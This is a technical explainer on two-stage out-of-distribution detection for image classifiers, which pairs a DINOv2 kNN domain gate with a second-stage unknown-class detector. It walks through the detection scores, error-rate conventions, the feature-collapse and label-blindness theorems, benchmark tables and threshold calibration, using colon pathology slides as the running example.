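# Two-stage out-of-distribution detection: checking the domain of an input before checking for unknown classes

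## What a two-stage detector is asked to decide

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. A standard classifier has no output for "none of these", so a network trained on ten kinds of tissue returns one of those ten labels for any picture, often with high confidence. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of catching inputs whose true class was absent from training, before anybody relies on the label. A two-stage detector splits this task between two models. The first, called the gate, checks whether an input belongs to the domain, meaning the kind of input the system is built for, and rejects it if not. The second-stage detector then tests whether the class of each accepted input was absent from training.

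*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) tested two-stage detection on datasets that included microscope slides of colon tissue, and it calls the gate a domain filter. Suppose a classifier that sorts such slides by tissue type receives four images.

| Image | In the domain? | Class in training? | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon slide, trained tissue class | Yes | Yes | Classify it |
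| Colon slide, untrained tissue class | Yes | No | Reject it as an unknown class |
| Chest X-ray | No | No | Reject it as out-of-domain |
| Colon slide, trained tissue class, new scanner | Yes | Yes | Disputed |

The slide showing a tissue class the classifier was not trained on is an unknown-class input. It is dangerous because it looks like the slides the classifier handles well. Any label the classifier gives it will be wrong, so it should go to a pathologist. The chest X-ray is an out-of-domain input. Any tissue label would be wrong for it too, but the likely fault is in whatever sent an X-ray to a pathology system. Yang, Kar and colleagues give this mix-up, caused by mislabelled data, as an example of how foreign images get into deployed systems, but they cite no actual incident.

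The fourth slide shows familiar tissue, perhaps with different colours or sharpness. The detector should accept it if the classifier still labels it correctly, and reject it if the new scanner has changed the image enough to make the prediction wrong. Researchers disagree about how to treat such images. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, built a COVID-19 benchmark in which the system should accept chest X-rays from other hospitals or machines. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that some changes of appearance put an image beyond what the model can reliably handle, and that a detector should then reject it.

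### Domains, classes and shifts

A domain is a kind of input regardless of class, such as colon pathology slides or satellite photographs. A class is one of the labels within a domain. Yang, Kar and colleagues formalise this with two labelling functions, one that gives each input its domain and one that gives it its class. For single-domain training, where every training example has the same domain value, they assume that an input with any other domain value must have a class outside the training set. The whole design depends on this assumption, because it justifies having the gate reject an out-of-domain image without considering its class.

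The designer chooses how wide the domain is. Domains nest, as cats do within mammals and mammals within animals. If the designer of the colon system defines the domain as "colon slides", a kidney slide is out-of-domain and the gate should reject it. If the domain is "tissue under a microscope", the same slide is an unknown-class input and the second stage should reject it.

The four images are separated by two kinds of change. Semantic shift is the appearance of classes that were absent from training. Covariate shift is a change in how inputs look while their classes stay the same. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) expresses covariate shift as a difference in $P(X)$, the distribution of inputs, between training and use, while $P(Y|X)$, the relation of labels to inputs, stays the same. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*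 (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) draws the two shifts as separate axes of a graph. The slide of untrained tissue differs from the training data along the semantic axis alone, and the slide from the new scanner differs along the covariate axis alone. The chest X-ray differs greatly along both.

Researchers disagree about whether "out-of-distribution" covers both semantic and covariate shift. Tamang and colleagues apply the term to either. Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues (2025), in *COOkeD*, reserve it for semantic shift and treat images with only a covariate shift as in-distribution, since the classifier should be able to label them. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes this narrower usage as mainstream, and Yang, Kar and colleagues adopt that usage. Under the narrower definition, the slide from the new scanner is a valid input, and a detector that rejects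 it makes an error, even if the error is excusable.

Benchmarks also use the terms "near" and "far" OOD, which usually describe how closely an unfamiliar image resembles the training data. These terms do not correspond to the two stages, because for a classifier trained on a single domain, images from both groups normally come from outside the domain. Yang, Kar and colleagues therefore use a third term, "adjacent" OOD, for classes held out of the same dataset, and these correspond to unknown-class inputs.

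### How the common scores work

Each stage needs a score for how unusual an input is and a threshold to compare it with. Most scores are computed from either a neural network's features or its outputs. The features are a long list of numbers that the network computes from the image near its end. The last layer converts them into logits, one raw value per class, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

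**Maximum softmax probability** is the oldest and simplest of the common scores. The detector treats a low probability for the predicted class as a warning sign. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) introduced it as a baseline and warned that the probability is a misleading measure of confidence when viewed in isolation. One reason is that softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 12, 4 and 3 give exactly the same probabilities as logits of 5, −3 and −4. In both cases the top class gets more than 99.9%.

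**Energy** keeps the information that softmax drops. In its usual form it is

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_i e^{f_i(x)},$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the logit for class $i$. For the two sets of logits above, the energies are about −12 and −5, and the higher value marks the more suspicious input. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, give a real case: a network trained on everyday objects and animals assigned a top probability of 1.0 to a familiar image and 0.99 to a photograph of a house number, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. Energy has flaws of its own. Some classes receive larger logits than others as a matter of habit, whatever the image, and *TriScore* (2026) subtracts each class's average logit before computing the energy for that reason.

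**Mahalanobis distance** works on features. The detector computes the average feature vector of each training class, plus one covariance matrix, shared by all classes, that records how features spread around those averages. A new image's score is its distance to the closest class average,

$$\min_c \,(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c),$$

with $z$ the image's features, $\mu_c$ the average for class $c$ and $\Sigma$ the shared covariance. The matrix makes a deviation count for more in directions where training features hardly vary. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) applied this at several layers of the network. The method assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of the same shape, which need not be true. A later variant, described in *MahaVar* (2026), first scales every feature vector to length one, which brings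 the clouds closer to that assumption.

**kNN distance** does not assume that the features of each class are normally distributed. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on the features of their own network and found that the classes were not normally distributed. Their method scales the features of the new image and of every training image to length one, then takes the k-th smallest distance from the new image to the training images. With k = 50, an image is suspicious if its fiftieth-closest training image is far away. The system must keep the features of its training set and search them for each input.

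**ReAct** (2021) is better seen as a correction applied before another score. It caps the features in the last layer before the logits at a ceiling taken from training data, such as the value that 90% of the training features fall below. The network computes its logits from the capped features, and the detector computes energy or some other score from those logits. The idea is that unfamiliar images sometimes produce a few abnormally large features, which inflate the logits and make the image look familiar.

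No score on this list is best on every dataset. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark of about forty methods, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found that ReAct was very strong on the large ImageNet dataset but less competitive on small ones, while kNN distance showed roughly the opposite pattern. A two-stage detector therefore doesn't fix which score its second stage uses. Yang, Kar and colleagues tried Mahalanobis distance, kNN distance and ReAct there.

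### Reading the error rates

A detector errs when it rejects a valid input (a false rejection) or accepts an OOD input (a miss). Moving the threshold makes one error rarer and the other more common, so papers report summary figures, mainly FPR@95 and AUROC.

Suppose a detector has given an anomaly score to each image in a test set of 20 valid slides and 20 OOD images. From lowest score to highest, the order is 1 OOD image, 12 valid slides, 2 OOD images, 7 valid slides, 17 OOD images and 1 valid slide.

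Zhang and colleagues define FPR@95 as the share of valid inputs the detector rejects when its threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs, so lower is better. Here, the threshold must catch 19 of the 20 OOD inputs. To do that, it has to sit just above the first 12 valid slides, and the detector rejects the other 8. FPR@95 is therefore 8 out of 20, or 40%.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen valid one. In the example, the OOD image scores higher in 347 of the 400 such pairs, so the AUROC is about 87%. Guessing would give 50%, and a perfect detector would give 100%.

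Many papers use the name FPR@95, or FPR95, for a different measure. Liu and colleagues, like Sun and colleagues, set the threshold so that 95% of valid inputs pass, then report the share of OOD inputs that also pass. On the forty images above, that threshold passes 19 valid slides and 3 OOD images, so the rate is 15% instead of 40%, even though the detector and its scores are unchanged. AUROC is the same under both conventions. Rates reported under different conventions should not be compared. Liu and colleagues report that energy cut the average rate from 51.04% to 33.01%, which is the share of OOD images accepted. Yang, Kar and colleagues report 59.1% for maximum softmax probability on held-out colon classes, which is the share of valid slides rejected by a threshold strict enough to catch 95% of the unknown-class slides.

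The reverse convention has the advantage that an operator can set its threshold using only valid data, which any deployment has. Setting a threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs requires a sample of the OOD inputs the detector will encounter, which operators usually don't have.

### From input to output

With the pieces defined, the two-stage detector of Yang, Kar and colleagues runs as follows.

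1. An image arrives. A general-purpose vision model, DINOv2, which its developers trained without labels on a large and varied collection of images, converts it into features.
2. The gate measures the kNN distance from those features to the DINOv2 features of the classifier's training images. If the distance exceeds the gate's threshold, the system rejects the image as out-of-domain and stops.
3. If the image passes, the second-stage detector computes its own score from the network trained on the tissue labels. If that score exceeds a second threshold, the system rejects the image as an unknown class.
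4. If the image passes again, the system returns the classifier's label.

The two stages are designed to use different features because training on a single domain's labels tends to remove the information that identifies the domain.

In the running example, the chest X-ray should stop at step 2. The slide of tissue the classifier wasn't trained on should pass step 2, because it is a colon slide, and stop at step 3. The ordinary slide should reach step 4. Either stage may reject the slide from the new scanner, or both may pass it and leave the classifier to label it, correctly or not.

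An image that the gate rejects never reaches the second stage, so a valid slide rejected there by mistake cannot be recovered later. The published algorithm returns the same answer, "OOD", for a rejection at either stage. It would help a hospital to record which stage rejected the image, because a run of rejections at the gate suggests that somebody should check the file routing, while an image rejected at the second stage should go to a pathologist.

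The name "two-stage" is also used for methods that are trained in two steps. The first step filters the training data, for instance to remove suspected anomalies, and the second trains one detector on what remains. Once trained, such a method is a single-stage detector, because it computes one score and compares it with one threshold for both X-rays and unfamiliar tissue. The COOkeD system of Humblot-Renaux and colleagues is also single-stage, because it runs three classifiers on every image but averages their probabilities into a single score.

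## Why one set of features rarely answers both questions

Running two networks on an image takes more compute than running one, so the two-stage design needs a justification. The usual one is that training determines what information a network's features contain. Training on tissue labels tends to remove information about the domain, while a network trained without those labels may never capture the differences between tissues. Three papers from a group at the Rochester Institute of Technology support this argument with proofs and measurements, of which the measurements are more convincing.

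### The domain feature collapse theorem

Yang and colleagues published the argument about label training in *Domain Feature Collapse* in December 2025. They split each input $x$ into domain features, $x_d$, and class features, $x_y$. The domain features are the smallest set that reveals which domain the input comes from, and the class features are the smallest set that reveals its class. For a colon slide, $x_d$ might include the general look of stained tissue under magnification, and $x_y$ might include the cell shapes that distinguish tumour from muscle. The two parts must also be independent, so knowing one doesn't help you guess the other.

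The theorem uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy $H(a)$ is the uncertainty in a variable $a$, measured here in bits. A label with six equally common values has an entropy of about 2.6 bits. The mutual information $I(a;b)$ is the amount by which knowing $a$ reduces the uncertainty in $b$, and it is zero when the two are independent.

Yang and colleagues treat training as a search for features $z$ that minimise the information bottleneck loss

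$$\mathcal{L} = I(x;z) - \beta I(z;y).$$

The first term is a charge for everything the features record about the image. The second is a reward for what they record about the label $y$, and $\beta$ sets how much the reward counts. The features must also be sufficient, which means that they keep everything in the image that helps to predict the label. The theorem then states that if all the training data come from one domain, any sufficient features that minimise this loss satisfy

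$$I(x_d;z) = 0.$$

The learned features contain no information about the domain features. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies Barney, a purple cartoon character, as a dinosaur because it ignores the colour.

The proof compares the possible kinds of features and eliminates all but one.

1. The image completely determines its features, so $I(x;z)$ is simply $H(z)$, and the loss becomes $H(z) - \beta I(z;y)$.
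2. All sufficient features contain the same amount of information about the label, namely all that the image offers. The second term is therefore equal for every candidate, and the winner is whichever has the smallest $H(z)$.
3. Within a single domain, the class features alone determine the label. Features that depend only on $x_y$ can therefore be sufficient, and the leanest of them hold exactly as much information as the label does.
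4. Features that depend only on $x_d$ are independent of the label, so they cannot classify anything.
5. Features that depend on both parts must hold the label information plus something about $x_d$. Independence means that the two cannot overlap, so the extra information increases $H(z)$, and these features lose to those in step 3.

Suppose there are six equally common tissue classes, and half the slides in each class have a dark stain and half a light one. Features that record only the class hold about 2.6 bits of information, and recording the stain as well brings the total to about 3.6 bits. The extra bit increases the penalty on retained information but doesn't help predict the class.

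### When the loss of information is partial

Real networks do not compress their inputs this thoroughly, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. To cover partial compression they use Fano's inequality, which sets a minimum error rate for anyone who guesses one variable from another. Suppose that half of a detector's inputs come from the domain and half from elsewhere, and that the detector must tell them apart using the features $z$. With $d$ for the true domain and $e$ for the error rate, the inequality reduces to

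$$H_b(e) \geq 1 - I(d;z),$$

where $H_b(e)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $e$. If the features hold no information about the domain, the detector is wrong half the time. If they hold 0.1 bits, it is wrong at least 32% of the time, and if they hold half a bit, at least 11%. No choice of score can beat these limits.

The inequality is much less useful in the other direction. An error rate of 1% proves that a detector's features hold at least 0.92 bits about the domain, but a high error rate doesn't prove that the features lack this information, because the detector's score may fail to use it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their experiments do not directly measure $I(x_d;z)$.

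They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on colon slides and tested several scores on its features. For out-of-domain inputs, FPR@95 was 70.7% with energy and 12.5% with Mahalanobis distance. Both scores came from the same network, so missing information cannot explain most of energy's failure.

### The geometric account

In a March 2026 follow-up, *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for why some scores fail to use the information. They call the problem domain-sensitivity collapse.

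A ResNet-50 turns each image into 2,048 numbers, the coordinates of a point in 2,048-dimensional space. The average points of $C$ classes span at most $C-1$ dimensions, just as three points always lie in a plane. Training on class labels pulls the images of each class towards their class average. This leaves nearly all the variation between training images in the few directions that separate the classes, which form the class subspace.

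Effective rank measures how far this has gone. If $p_i$ is the share of the total variance that lies along the $i$-th principal direction, then

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big).$$

Variance spread evenly over four directions gives an effective rank of 4. Variance split 90 to 10 between two directions gives about 1.4.

When features have low rank, a distance score can fail to detect out-of-domain inputs. The squared distance between two images is the sum of their squared distance inside the class subspace and their squared distance outside it. Suppose the part of an image's features outside the subspace has an average squared length of at most $\tau^2$, for both valid and out-of-domain inputs. The outside part then adds at most $4\tau^2$ to the average squared distance. When $\tau$ is tiny, kNN distance depends almost entirely on where an image falls inside the class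 subspace, so an X-ray that falls near a tissue class there gets a score similar to that of a valid image.

Mahalanobis distance should work better because it magnifies deviations in directions where the training features hardly vary, but it may still miss a deviation that the network has shrunk to almost nothing. In practice, the calculation adds a small constant to every variance for numerical stability, which limits the magnification.

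Maximum softmax probability and energy are further limited because they use only the logits. The last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of the features, and training on labels aligns those weights with the class subspace. The weights are close to zero in directions outside the subspace, so a deviation in those directions barely changes any logit, even if it is still clear in the features. This would explain why energy did so much worse than Mahalanobis distance on the colon slides.

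### A worked example with two measurements

The appendix of *Beyond the Class Subspace* includes a linear model that can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose an image consists of two measurements. The first, $x_1$, is 1 for tissue A and −1 for tissue B. The second, $x_2$, depends on the domain and stays between −0.1 and 0.1 on every colon slide. The network computes one feature, $z = A_1x_1 + A_2x_2$, and chooses tissue A if $z$ is positive. Training minimises the classification loss plus a penalty on the squared weights, a common way to keep networks simple.

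| Input | $(x_1, x_2)$ | $z$ with weights (2, 0) | $z$ with weights (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slide of tissue A | (1, 0.1) | 2 | 2.1 |
| Slide of tissue B | (−1, 0.1) | −2 | −1.9 |
| Chest X-ray | (1, 10) | 2 | 12 |

Both sets of weights classify every slide correctly, with practically the same classification loss. The squared weights add up to 4 for (2, 0) and 5 for (2, 1), so training tends to produce (2, 0), even though (2, 1) would make the X-ray easy to detect. With (2, 0), the X-ray has the same feature as an ordinary slide of tissue A, so no score computed from $z$ can distinguish them.

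The collapse hides only differences that have nothing to do with the classes. The weights (2, 0) would still distinguish an X-ray at (4, 10) from the slides, giving it a feature of 8, because it also differs from them along the direction that separates the classes.

A faint trace of $x_2$ can also be enough to detect the X-ray with the right score. Suppose the network has another feature equal to 1% of $x_2$. It never exceeds 0.001 on colon slides but is 0.1 on the X-ray. If slides of the same tissue typically differ by 0.5 in the main feature, the 0.1 has little effect on a plain distance. Mahalanobis distance scales the 0.1 by the usual spread in that direction, which is at least a hundred times smaller, so the X-ray stands out provided the added constant is small enough.

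### What the rank measurements show

To test the geometric account, Yang and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on eight single-domain datasets, leaving out about a third of the classes each time. The table gives the effective rank of the features and the share of their variance within classes. The last two columns give FPR@95 for two scores on out-of-domain inputs.

| Dataset | Training classes | Effective rank | Variance within classes | Mahalanobis FPR@95 | Energy FPR@95 |
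|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon (pathology slides) | 6 | 5.2 | 1% | 12.7% | 70.7% |
| Tissue (kidney microscopy) | 5 | 5.3 | 7% | 3.7% | 79.2% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 7 | 8.1 | 7% | 13.7% | 50.1% |
| Fashion (clothing) | 7 | 6.2 | 3% | 6.3% | 15.8% |
| Food (dishes) | 67 | 65.3 | 2% | 52.2% | 62.9% |
| Yoga (poses) | 4 | 4.5 | 65% | 30.2% | 34.1% |
| Garbage (waste items) | 6 | 79.0 | 77% | 14.5% | 35.0% |
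| Rock (rock types) | 5 | 307.9 | 90% | 46.5% | 70.6% |

Six of the eight networks have an effective rank close to the number of training classes, although their features have 2,048 dimensions. This is good evidence that label training compresses features about as much as the account predicts. The exceptions are Rock and Garbage, whose photographs vary a great deal within each class. Yang and colleagues argue that a network cannot remove this variation without also losing cues it needs for classification.

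The link between compression and failed detection is weaker. The Rock network has by far the highest rank but is among the worst at detecting out-of-domain inputs, while the Tissue network, with a rank of 5.3, does best of all with Mahalanobis distance. We would expect the Rock network to do best if low rank were the main cause of failure, but the datasets differ in other ways that could account for this result. The Rock network had only 1,245 training images and classified about two thirds of its test images correctly. Valid rock photographs are also so varied that an unrelated image may not stand out among them.

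Comparisons within one dataset avoid some of these problems. Teacher-guided training, which is meant to restore the lost directions, raised the effective rank on seven of the eight datasets and also reduced the average error. But it does this by teaching the network about the domain, so these results don't establish that the higher rank itself reduced the error.

Yang and colleagues also measured how much of each image's features lay outside the class subspace. In 38 of 40 training runs, OOD inputs had more outside it, on average, than valid inputs. They count this as a successful prediction because their account places the signal there. But the result also limits the account, because its argument about distances relies on this part being negligible for both groups. Some of the signal survived in these networks, and the detection scores differed in how well they captured it.

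### How far the theorem reaches

The steps of the proof are valid, so its conclusion depends on its assumptions, the most demanding of which is full compression. Minimal sufficient features hold exactly as much information as the label, so for six tissue classes they amount to the label itself. Every training slide of a given tissue would then have identical features. These features would have lost the domain and also the finer differences between slides that a second-stage detector relies on. The theorem therefore describes an extreme that no useful detector reaches, and it can't explain why supervised features keep some kinds of information better than others.

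Independence is also doubtful. The colours of a stained slide show that it is a pathology image, and they may also help to distinguish one tissue from another. A network is likely to keep a feature that is useful for both purposes, but the theorem does not cover such features because its definition excludes them.

A deeper difficulty is that the theorem measures information on training data from a single domain. The domain label is constant there, so its entropy is zero and no features can hold information about it, whether they are a tissue classifier's, DINOv2's or the raw pixels. The appendix restricts the proofs to variables with nonzero entropy, which excludes a domain label that is constant by assumption. The theorem still applies to domain features that vary between training slides, such as the darkness of the stain. But a network whose features don't capture small differences in stain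 may still capture the difference between a slide and an X-ray.

In the two-measurement example, suppose $x_2$ is exactly 0 on every training slide. The features then hold no information about $x_2$, whether $A_2$ is 0 or 1. Yet the network with $A_2 = 0$ cannot detect the X-ray, while the one with $A_2 = 1$ detects it easily. The mutual information on the training data is the same for both networks, so we cannot use it to predict how either will respond to another domain. Fano's inequality needs the mutual information measured on a mixture of domains, and the theorem does not relate that quantity to the one measured on the training data.

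Something other than the labels must therefore determine which of the two networks training produces. When $x_2$ is fixed at 0, the classification loss does not depend on $A_2$, so training without a penalty would leave $A_2$ at its initial value. The penalty shrinks it. *Beyond the Class Subspace* lists other influences of this kind, including the random crops and colour changes applied to training images, which train a network to ignore style. The strength of these influences varies between training runs, so collapse is better understood as a tendency than as the inevitable result that the 2025 paper describes.

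Results from fine-tuning fit this reading. *Domain Feature Collapse* argues that training on one domain's labels pushes a network towards collapse whatever its starting point. Yet when Yang and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2 on colon labels, Mahalanobis distance on the resulting features had an FPR@95 of 0.06% for out-of-domain inputs. The same procedure gave 37% on Food and 48% on Yoga, so fine-tuning did serious harm on some datasets but almost none on others. Kumar and colleagues, a separate group cited in the 2026 paper, provide further evidence. They found that fine-tuning a whole pretrained network can distort its features, and that it scored up to 7% worse on out-of-distribution benchmarks than training only a new last layer.

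### Label blindness, the opposite failure

Training on labels can discard information about the domain, which training without labels might preserve. However, *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, ICLR 2025) argues that training without labels creates the opposite problem, losing information about the classes.

A network trained without class labels still needs a training task, called a surrogate task. In SimCLR, a widely used method, the network learns to match two altered copies of the same photograph. Other methods train the network to predict how far an image has been rotated. Suppose that one part of the input, $x_1$, is enough to solve the surrogate task, while an independent part, $x_2$, determines the class. The label blindness theorem states that fully compressed features for the surrogate task satisfy $I(x_2;z)=0$, so they contain no information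 about the class. The proof is the one above with the surrogate task in place of the label.

A further lemma shows that the designer's choice of training classes passes no class information to the network, because selecting images by $x_2$ leaves the distribution of an independent $x_1$ unchanged.

In photographs of faces, for example, a network can match two copies of a portrait by hair or head shape, without using the expression. Yang, Yu and Desell mapped the parts of the image that most affected a SimCLR network trained on faces, and the eyebrows and mouth did not stand out. A detector built on such features has little information for recognizing an expression that was absent from training.

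This theorem also assumes full compression and independence, but few surrogate tasks are completely unrelated to the classes. Yang, Yu and Desell use Fano's inequality again to argue that the error rate is still high when the relation is weak. Experiments are needed to determine how weak the relation is in practice.

### The adjacent OOD benchmark

Ordinary benchmarks could not settle the question, because they usually take their valid inputs and their OOD inputs from different datasets. A detector can then succeed by using differences unrelated to class. The adjacent OOD benchmark avoids this problem by taking both from the same dataset. In the 2025 version, Yang, Yu and Desell held out a random quarter of the classes, trained on the rest, and tested whether the detector could identify images from the held-out classes. They repeated this with three random choices of classes. In later papers,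 the group left out about a third of the classes and used five random choices.

They argue that deployed systems can't avoid this kind of input, since any finite sample may miss a class. For example, a dataset of diseases compiled today can't include diseases that have yet to appear. The risk is negligible only when the list of classes is closed, as it is for aircraft of the Second World War.

The main tests used three datasets. One has about 36,000 photographs of faces, each showing one of seven expressions. Another has 16,185 photographs of 196 car models, and the third has 101,000 photographs of 101 dishes. The table gives the AUROC for unknown-class inputs.

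| Method | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on the labels, maximum softmax probability | 70.8% | 69.2% | 78.8% |
| SimCLR, kNN distance | 52.0% | 52.5% | 61.1% |
| Rotation task, kNN distance | 46.1% | 51.1% | 49.7% |
| Diffusion model, quality of repainted images | 54.7% | 53.8% | 52.9% |
| CLIPN, its "agree to differ" score | 44.2% | 81.1% | 84.9% |

The three methods that used no labels scored close to chance, apart from SimCLR on food. The labelled network did better on all three datasets with the simplest score available, although an AUROC of about 70% is still poor. SimCLR had still learned useful features. They scored 52.0% on unfamiliar expressions but 99.7% at telling faces from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and a standard benchmark would have reported only the second figure.

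Blindness was much milder when the classes looked very different. On CIFAR-10, with some classes left out, SimCLR reached 77.6%, compared with 85.3% for the network trained with labels. Features that can match two copies of a photograph will probably also separate an aeroplane from a dog.

CLIPN was the exception among the methods that did not train on the dataset's labels. It builds on CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text, and is called zero-shot because it needs only the class names, with no training on the new dataset. It beat the network trained with labels by a clear margin on cars and food, but it fell below chance on faces, where its best alternative score reached only 58.7%.

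Yang, Yu and Desell traced the difference to the captions in CLIPN's training data. Many of those captions named a car's make and model, or a particular dish, and accompanied pictures much like those in the test. Captions containing the word "angry" often accompanied pictures without a human face, such as a picture of a fist. The label blindness theorem does not cover CLIPN, because captions are a kind of label. CLIPN's results suggest that the second stage needs features from training that made the relevant distinctions, though those distinctions need not come from labels for the task itself.

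### What follows for using two feature spaces

DINOv2, the model the gate uses, was trained without labels and shows the same imbalance as SimCLR. Yang and colleagues applied kNN distance to features from DINOv2 and from a ResNet-50 trained on each dataset's labels, then averaged the results over ten datasets.

| Features | FPR@95, out-of-domain inputs | FPR@95, unknown-class inputs |
|---|---|---|
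| DINOv2, no further training | 0.9% | 79.7% |
| ResNet-50 trained on the labels | 25.8% | 64.4% |

The best argument for using both sets of features is that each is better at one of the jobs, and this does not depend on either theorem. DINOv2 almost solves the detection of out-of-domain inputs, but the supervised features are only somewhat better than DINOv2 at detecting unknown classes and still do it badly. The second stage therefore remains unreliable even with its own features, and the 2026 paper describes detecting unknown classes as largely unsolved.

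The results leave open whether a single set of features could do both jobs. *Domain Feature Collapse* comes close to claiming that this is impossible, but its theorem covers only networks trained solely on the labels of one domain. It does not cover a network with a second training objective, which is what teacher-guided training tries to build. Joining the two lists of features end to end would also produce a single representation that holds both kinds of information, but it would then be difficult to find a score that uses both well.

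Some datasets are exceptions. On Fashion, DINOv2's features also beat the ResNet-50's on unknown-class inputs, with an FPR@95 of 65.6% against 79.0%. On colon slides, the fine-tuned DINOv2 that scored 0.06% on out-of-domain inputs scored 37% on unknown tissue, better than the separately trained ResNet-50 did with any of the detection scores tested.

DINOv2's features do contain information about class, although *Beyond the Class Subspace* claims that they contain none for colon slides. On those slides, Mahalanobis distance on DINOv2's features had an FPR@95 of 100% for unknown tissue. Its AUROC was 28.6%, whereas uninformative features would give 50%, so the score tended to rank unknown tissue as more familiar than trained tissue. kNN distance on features from the same model had an AUROC of 73.0%.

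A designer therefore has to choose features and a score together, and test the combination on both held-out classes and images from other domains. Testing DINOv2 only on other domains would show the 0.9% but not the 79.7% on held-out classes.

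## How the domain gate is built and calibrated

DINOv2's features already separate colon slides from most other images, so a gate can use them without training. The gate consists of a stored set of features, a distance measure and a threshold. The threshold needs the most care because it determines how many valid inputs the gate rejects.

### The kNN gate step by step

Yang and colleagues use the small version of DINOv2, which turns an image into 384 numbers. They keep its weights frozen. The gate works in four steps.

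1. Run all of the classifier's training images through DINOv2, scale each feature vector to length one and store it.
2. For each training image, find the distance to its fiftieth-nearest training image.
3. Set the threshold $t_d$ at the 99th percentile of these distances, so that 99% of the training images fall at or below it.
4. When a new image arrives, compute its features in the same way and find the distance to its fiftieth-nearest training image. Reject the new image if that distance exceeds $t_d$.

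None of these steps uses class labels, so an operator can add unlabelled colon slides to the stored set. Some of these slides can show tissue that was absent from training, because the gate is supposed to accept such slides.

Using the fiftieth neighbour instead of the nearest prevents a single odd training image from making an out-of-domain image look in-domain. The fifty neighbours don't have to share a class, because the gate only has to measure closeness to the domain as a whole. One of the test datasets has 2,786 photographs of 75 kinds of butterfly, or about 37 of each, so a typical butterfly's fifty neighbours must include other kinds.

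### A worked example

Suppose DINOv2 produced a single number for each image, the training set had ten colon slides, and the gate used the second-nearest neighbour and the 90th percentile. The ten features are 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 1.7, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2 and 3.0. The last slide is an outlier, perhaps because it has pen marks on it.

In the same order, the distances to the second-nearest other slide are 0.3, then 0.2 seven times, then 0.3 and 1.0. Nine of these ten distances are at most 0.3, so the threshold is 0.3. Three new images now arrive.

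| New image | Feature | Distance to nearest | Distance to second-nearest | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary colon slide | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Accept |
| Slightly unusual colon slide | 2.25 | 0.05 | 0.25 | Accept |
| Chest X-ray | 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | Reject |

The X-ray lies close to the slide with the pen marks. A gate that used only the nearest neighbour would have a threshold of 0.2 and accept the X-ray, whose nearest neighbour is 0.1 away. A gate that used the second neighbour but set its threshold at the largest training distance, 1.0, would also accept it. The choices of k and percentile both protect the gate against odd training images.

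Lowering the percentile gives more of this protection but rejects more valid inputs. If new slides resemble the training slides, a gate set at the 99th percentile rejects about 1% of them, however good its features are. Yang and colleagues also tried the 98th and 99.9th percentiles. At the 99th percentile, the threshold was about 0.47 for colon slides, 1.08 for food photographs, and 1.78 for the Rock dataset, where a few unusual photographs raised it.

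### Which images to calibrate on

The published algorithm does not specify whether a training image counts as its own neighbour in step 2. If it does, the image is its own nearest neighbour at distance zero, and its fiftieth neighbour is only the forty-ninth other image. For a new image, all fifty neighbours are other images, so the threshold comes out slightly too strict. In the worked example, it would drop from 0.3 to 0.2, and the gate would wrongly reject the slide at 2.25. The effect is small with k = 50 and thousands of images, but excluding each image from its own neighbours has no downside.

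Near-duplicates cause the same error on a larger scale. Suppose a training set has 200 small image patches from each of 100 patients. If patches from the same patient look alike, a training patch's fiftieth-nearest neighbour will usually come from the same patient, at a distance of perhaps 0.2. A new patient has no patches in the training set, so the fiftieth-nearest neighbour of a new patient's patch comes from someone else, at a distance of perhaps 0.5. A threshold of 0.25 would accept most training patches but reject nearly everything from new patients. Frames from one video cause the same problem.

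The remedy is to leave out all images from the same patient or video when computing each training distance. Removing only exact copies is not enough, because similar images cause the problem.

Alternatively, the operator can calibrate on images held out of the stored set. This is essential for a network trained on the tissue labels, because training pulls the training images closer together than new ones. A frozen DINOv2 has not been fitted to the slides, so distances between training images are a reasonable substitute once the operator has accounted for self-neighbours and near-duplicates. Held-out images are still safer, provided that the operator holds out whole patients.

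### Conformal p-values

Held-out images also allow a more exact form of calibration. The operator computes the kNN distance from each of $n$ held-out valid images to the stored set, giving scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$. A new image with distance $s$ then gets the conformal p-value

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \geq s\}}{n+1},$$

where the count covers the calibration images that are at least as far from the stored set as the new one. The gate rejects the image if $p$ is at or below a chosen level, such as 0.01. With 199 calibration slides, of which three are at least as far out as the new image, $p$ is 4/200, or 0.02, and the gate accepts it.

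The method guarantees that the gate rejects a valid input with probability at most the chosen level. This requires the scores to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the $n$ calibration scores and the new score is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ ranks, and $p$ is 0.01 or less only when the score ranks in the most extreme 1%. The guarantee holds regardless of the shape of the distribution or the quality of the features.

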